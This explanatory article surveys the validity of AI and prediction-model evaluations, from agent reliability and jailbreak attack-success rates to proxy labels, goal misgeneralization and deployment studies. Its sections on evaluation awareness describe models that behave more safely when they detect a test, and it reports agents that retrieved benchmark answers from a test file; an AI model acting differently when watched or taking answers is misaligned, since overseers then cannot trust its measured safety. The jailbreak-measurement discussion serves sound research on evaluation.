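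Safety has improved a great deal by this measure. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that the 2024 model broke a rule in 64% of its tasks and scored 0.55 for safety. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% and scored 0.96. The most common violations across all models were wrong charges and refunds.

Averaging still hides some of the differences the formula was meant to expose. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96, and its violations had an average severity of 0.6. An agent that broke rules in just under 4% of tasks, always with the highest severity, would get the same score, though an airline might much prefer one to the other. The weights also treat four minor violations as equal to one grave one, which is a value judgment like the choice of *c* for missed melanomas.

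### How far to trust the reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are too few to detect small differences. They also tried only one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark. They set each model's randomness as low as it allowed, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

Faults in a test can distort reliability scores. While preparing the final version, the Princeton researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from copies of the test online, and they blocked both. They also found that a missing component had made the agent fail every task involving a certain kind of spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

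On τ-bench, another language model plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on the benchmark's retail tasks in which changing the simulated customer shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 points. If the customer's messages vary between runs, they may cause some of the inconsistency that testers attribute to the agent. The paper also cites an audit in which agents that did nothing, and so would be perfectly consistent, passed 38% of a set of airline tasks.

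One objection to scoring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant to current agents. The objection still has some force well below perfect accuracy, because accuracy sets a minimum on expected consistency. If an agent's runs are independent and its accuracy is *a*, it can be expected to solve at least *a*⁵ of the tasks in all five runs, however its failures are spread over tasks. That minimum is 17% for an accuracy of 70%, 59% for 90% and 95% for 99%. For the best current agents in the study, which have an accuracy of 80%, it is only 33%, so their accuracy leaves much of their consistency undetermined.

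Users may also want less consistency. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, and Rabanser and colleagues advise users to drop metrics that conflict with their purpose. They think reliability matters most when nobody reviews the agent's work. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reads its suggestions, but a customer-service agent with the same failure rate would give some customers wrong refunds.

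### Counting successful attacks

Other tests measure how well a chatbot resists deliberate attacks, which the tests above don't include. Testers collect requests that the chatbot should refuse, try to get it to comply, and report the attack success rate. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are invalid.

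One problem is the number of tries. They re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It had taken 392 replies to each request with its own method, selected the most promising, and counted the request as a success if the judge accepted that reply. The rival method got one reply per request. If a single try has probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

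$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries.

The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot always complies with the same 10% of harmful requests, and another has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request on each try. With one try per request, the attack success rates are 10% and 2%. With 50 tries, they are 10% and 64%. The single-try rate is more relevant if a service blocks users after one suspicious request, and the 50-try rate is more relevant if attackers can keep trying. Either way, the two chatbots' rates are comparable only if both are measured with the same number of tries.

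Repeated tries can also make an attack method look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to the older model Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each, and their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but any new method scored on its best of many tries should have to beat repeating the plain request.

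Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison fair. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, so a rate from one try can't be set against a rate from 392 tries. To make this checkable, they ask testers to write a threat model that states what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and may do. The second, measurement validity, requires the requests and the judge to match that threat model.

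The 160 requests show how a benchmark can lack validity. They were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that attacks defeated the policy, but a model that gives a helpful answer to a harmless question has not failed.

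Judges make mistakes as well, and they may make different ones for different systems. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that testers should expect to observe is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it labels 76% of successful attacks (the TPR) and 16% of failed ones (the FPR) as successful. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. One group of researchers noticed a similar problem in practice when their judges often mistook a safe kind of reply by Claude 2.1 for a harmful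 one, which rarely happened with other models.

Testers can correct for this if people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system. Rearranging the formula gives α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which comes to 50% for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method, which researchers rarely do.

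Their criticism applies to comparisons of rates, not to every use of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot can produce a certain harmful reply needs only one genuine example, however many attempts it takes.

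## Can systems with the same scores have learned different things?

Every score described so far depends only on a system's answers. Suppose an addition test had only two questions, 0 + 0 and 2 + 2. A program that multiplied the numbers would get full marks, and nobody could tell from its score that it had learned the wrong operation. Larger tests rule out more wrong rules, but seldom all of them. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained three models to answer questions about photographs while forcing them to rely on different visual clues. The three still gave identical answers on most of the data, including the part held out from training.

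### One recipe, many models

Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, so running the same program twice on the same data can produce two different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To see whether such models differ in ways that matter, they trained groups of models that differed only in these random numbers and ran stress tests, which probe behavior the ordinary test doesn't cover.

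Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, trained from different starting numbers, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet's standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On the most heavily pixelated pictures from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the damaged pictures. Taori and colleagues had found that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under changed conditions very well. But their models ranged from poor to excellent, while these 50 were nearly equal. The starting numbers mattered much less on ObjectNet's natural photographs, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

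The medical experiment used a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies on images from the United States and India, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test. The smaller sample alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Two copies had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that used the new camera and referred everyone above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer different numbers of patients depending on which copy it received.

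In a language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", for example, "she" must be the mechanic. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers also measured how much a pronoun's gender affected each model's tendency to link it to various jobs, and compared this with the share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models, so some relied on gender stereotypes far more than others. Accuracy hardly predicted which ones did (the rank correlation was 0.08). Models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble each other, which suggests that a company adapting someone else's model can inherit its reliance on stereotypes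 without the accuracy score revealing it.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that works on the test data but isn't what the developers wanted the model to learn. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin-lesion program that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous.

Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, 100 of them melanomas, and doctors have inked 90 of the melanomas and 20 of the harmless lesions. A program that detects only ink classifies 90 melanomas and 880 harmless lesions correctly, so its accuracy is 97%. A program that examines the lesion itself, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, has an accuracy of 94.5%. If a clinic then uses both on unmarked lesions from 1,000 new patients, 100 of them with melanoma, the higher-scoring ink program misses all 100 melanomas, while the other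 catches 90.

Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help, because ink does predict melanoma in them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from underspecification, in which a model that doesn't use the shortcut can score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it over a model that does.

The obvious remedy for both problems seems to be a better test. Someone who suspects that the ink affects a model's answers can photograph the same lesions with and without it and see whether the answers change. Researchers built a similar test, called HANS, for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, the right answer tends to be "yes" when the two sentences share many words. But "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although the words are the same. HANS consists of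 pairs on which shortcuts like relying on shared words fail. D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test, but their HANS scores varied widely and had almost no relationship to their standard scores.

Stress tests can sometimes tell apart models that have the same benchmark scores, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers build them for each application instead of relying on a few standard benchmarks. But a tester has to suspect a shortcut before testing for it, and the BERT models' results on one stress test were usually poor predictors of their results on another. A result also applies only to the trained copy that was tested, so a hospital whose supplier retrains a program, even with the same method and data, needs to run the stress tests again.

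Removing a shortcut doesn't always reduce a model's performance. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Two kinds of model sometimes predicted better survival for a worse cancer stage, with everything else held equal. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which factors should only ever raise or only ever lower survival, and built the answers into one type of model as constraints. This did not reduce its predictive performance, so the data alone could not show which version was right, and the choice depended on the clinicians' knowledge. If the clinicians were wrong, the constraints could suppress a surprising pattern that was real.

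### When the label is not the target

Better test items don't help if the labels record the wrong thing. Even an accurate label can record something other than what the developers care about. Such a label is called a proxy.

Many US health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The program was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but its manufacturer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which insurance records contain.

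The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the hospital's cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This was because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, discrimination and mistrust as likely explanations. The program did not use race as an input, but its accurate forecasts still reproduced the gap in costs.

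The program therefore left out some Black patients who were sicker than White patients it selected. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected to 46.5%.

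They also trained three new programs in the same way, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
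| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so any of them could have looked acceptable on the usual measures. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first program to the last. The last program's share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation could use the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a program has to predict.

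The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

There was some reason to predict cost, since the extra help was partly meant to save money. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, because the sickest patients may not be the ones whom extra nursing helps most. Still, the case shows that a good score for predicting costs is not evidence of a good forecast of need.

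Giving a program more information can improve its predictions of a stand-in while worsening its predictions of the real target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider programs that predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person is more likely to be arrested again. They have probably committed fewer offenses, though, because it takes fewer to build up the same record where police make more arrests. If neighborhoods have little influence on behavior, adding the neighborhood therefore improves the forecast of arrests and worsens the forecast of crime.

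Let *Y* be the real target, *Y′* the proxy, *Z* the extra clue and *X* everything else the program uses. For programs that are linear in *Z*, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving *Z* out gives a smaller average squared error on the real target if

$$\text{sign}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)] = -\,\text{sign}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)].$$

In words, among people whose other recorded attributes are the same, the clue goes up with the proxy and down with the target, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the target only by random noise, more information generally helps. Developers use a proxy because they can't observe the target, so they usually have to argue for the sign on the left instead of calculating it.

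### Agents that learn another goal

A reward can similarly match a goal other than the intended one. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was at the far right in every training level, but in random places in the test levels.

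The agent got through the levels as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior. Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, so no score on those levels could have shown which one the agent had learned to pursue.

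The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix once researchers knew what it was. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a different kind of agent trained with the coin always on the right, then learned to pursue it in the new levels without any reward there.

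Later work also explained why ordinary training allows the problem. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and only 1% of training levels have the coin somewhere unusual. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It also proves that training avoids the problem if it succeeds in minimizing the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result in any level, because ignoring the coin produces a large shortfall wherever the coin has moved. In the paper's maze experiments, existing methods of this kind were more reliable than standard training but still sometimes failed. Developers must also be able to generate the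 unusual levels and reward the right behavior in them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one can predict what an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, most of them on one object and then on another, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. By giving each object a single score, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than color, but an earlier agent trained by Langosco and colleagues to reach a yellow line favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Whether shape or color matters more evidently depends on the details of the setup, and all of these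 agents were tiny compared with current language models.

### Systems that recognize a test

Moving the coin shows what an agent pursues only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. People who test language models make the same assumption, which can fail when a model detects signs of a test. Like the surgical ink, these signs are present in the test but absent in use.

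Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it identifies as tests. If it recognizes 80% of test conversations and treats the rest as ordinary, the tester will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, about a third of the rate that users experience. Running more test conversations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1.8%.

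Models can often detect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites reports of this from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their own models, and finds that all the models it studied internally distinguished tests from ordinary use. It is less clear whether they act on the distinction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a 2026 finding by Aranguri and Bloom that models often behave more safely when they mention that they are in a test. This correlation doesn't show that awareness causes the safer behavior, because the kinds of test that models recognize may also be the kinds in which they behave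 well.

More reassuringly, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what the models did, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). However, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks can miss some cases that matter.

One possible remedy is to change the model's internal signals so that it behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues (not the team that studied prompt templates) tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators don't have. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case, published by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside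 evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

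## Do high scores predict good results in use?

To find out whether a system's answers help, researchers have to measure what happens when it is used in a hospital, a school or a software project. Such studies have had mixed results.

### A sepsis alarm in the hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

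Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised an alarm for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of its alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had also noticed many of these cases without the model. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

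University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two AUCs. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, a proxy label, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alarms that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Hospitals want alerts about patients whose sepsis doctors haven't yet recognized, and Epic's figure did not measure how well the model finds them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

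In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. This time the outside results were about as good as Epic's own. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the model scored 0.82 to 0.92 at the four sites. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

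| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of alarms were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common as at MetroHealth. The cut-offs also differed between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

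Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the alarms saved lives. Their accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because they counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm could prompt those orders and so be counted as correct partly because of its own effect. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after the hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that any such effect was small. But the first version had already been raising alarms there, so the comparison cannot rule out the effect.

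### Forecasting who will drop out of school

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which predicted whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each student and labeled the student's risk low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and under 70% of those labeled high risk.

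The department wanted these predictions to raise graduation rates. That is harder to check, because nobody knows how many high-risk students would have graduated without the label. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students on either side of the cut-off. DEWS labeled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. A student with a prediction of 75.4% got the label and one with 75.6% did not, though the two were practically alike. Any sudden jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is therefore probably an effect of the label. With *u* for the prediction plus its margin, and *Y* equal to 1 for students who graduate and 0 for the rest, the effect is

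$$\tau = \lim_{u \uparrow 0.785}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid u] \;-\; \lim_{u \downarrow 0.785}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid u].$$

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Perdomo and colleagues applied it to 1,888 students near the cut-off and estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect may have been zero.

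This result is weak evidence that DEWS achieved nothing. A gain of 5 points would matter, since it is about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But so few students were near the cut-off that the estimate would have needed to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. The method also measures only the effect of the label. If counselors used the system to help students on both sides of the cut-off, the two groups would look the same even if everyone had benefited.

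Perdomo and colleagues describe two earlier randomized trials that measured the effect of having a warning system at all. The first covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly but no other outcome had improved. The schools had struggled to put the system into practice. The second trial, in 41 schools over two years, led to similar conclusions.

Accurate predictions do little good unless people know how to act on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions for acting on the predictions and did not systematically record what the schools did. So if the predictions had little effect, it would be hard to tell whether the schools had offered the wrong help or none.

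Perdomo and colleagues argue that more accurate predictions would not have made much difference. They trained one model on individual students' records and facts about their schools and districts, and another on the school and district facts alone. They then compared the 11% of students each model rated least likely to graduate. In the first model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the second's, so the first model was better at finding future dropouts. But if tutoring raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, tutoring 1,000 students from either group produces 50 more graduates.

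This argument depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The school-based model would also miss struggling students at good schools. Perdomo and colleagues consider that acceptable in Wisconsin, where dropouts are heavily concentrated in a few poor urban districts, but they warn against applying the conclusion to places like New York City.

The AUC also did not reveal a problem in how DEWS ranked students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was about 80%, DEWS predicted a chance of around 35% for White students and around 60% for non-White students. A school that helped the students with the lowest predictions first would have reached the White students before the non-White students, although one of the system's stated goals was to help disadvantaged groups.

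### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with its users

A chatbot's medical knowledge helps patients only if they can obtain it through conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in one or two of ten medical cases. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

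Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
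|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants using the models chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

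Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants gave as answers, 38.7% were right, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

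The gap of about 60 points in naming conditions between the models alone and people using them probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because it has a single right answer. On that task, the models alone did at least 12 points better on average than people using them, though the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

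The usual tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, on which 60% is roughly a pass. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching case. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different cases than people did.

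People who are ill might describe their symptoms more fully than volunteers reading a description, or they might be too frightened to. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the three in the study already had most of what these cases required, so it matters more whether newer models are better at getting missing details from patients and making the important advice clear. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users, and recommend testing with people before any release.

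### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending in 2026, counts a bug fix as successful if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also has to accept it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

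Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval counts as reaching 50% of the human level. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 points below their scores on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

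The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because METR calculated them as if the human approval rate of 68% were exact. With only 47 human fixes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model with 34% approval anywhere from 62% to 42% of the human level. METR also reports a result that depends less on close calls between approving and rejecting a fix. It asked the maintainers how far each fix had got toward being acceptable and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human fixes succeeded by this measure, and the models' scores still fell by about half.

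Some of the rejected AI fixes had poor style or ignored a project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. But METR also told the maintainers not to mind if a fix came without new tests, which favored the models.

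The benefit to programmers also depends on how they work with a model. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. More recently, Epoch AI, a research institute, found evidence of large gains in 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of their working days, contributors produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models made these time estimates, and the data leave out rejected changes, so the results cannot show whether the gap that METR found has closed.

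### Breast screening in Sweden

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both studied in randomized trials. The largest result comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public screening program, published in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

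Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, a program gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 105,915 eligible women entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, about half in each group.

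The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Screening should ideally have caught many of these. The table combines figures from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates and the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

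| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without significantly more false alarms, and it cut radiologists' readings by 44%. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that the 12% fall in interval cancers was not. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did, however, achieve its aim of showing that interval cancers would not become appreciably more common when AI replaced much of the second reading.

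The rise in sensitivity does not by itself prove that women benefited, because finding more cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause trouble also raises sensitivity. The trial counted interval cancers as the missed ones, so sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If all the extra cancers in the AI group had been harmless, and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The details of the trial make this unlikely. According to the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Epocrates reports that the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

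Results from routine screening agree with the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after AI was introduced, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These studies did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

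MASAI tested a complete procedure, including what radiologists should do with each score, against the procedure already in use. Wisconsin's schools had no such rule for acting on a risk label. The program's accuracy alone would have been a poor substitute for the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which had gone undetected at screening.

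### Predictions that make themselves come true

After adopting a prediction model, hospitals often monitor its accuracy to check that it still works. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that accuracy can rise because the model is harming patients.

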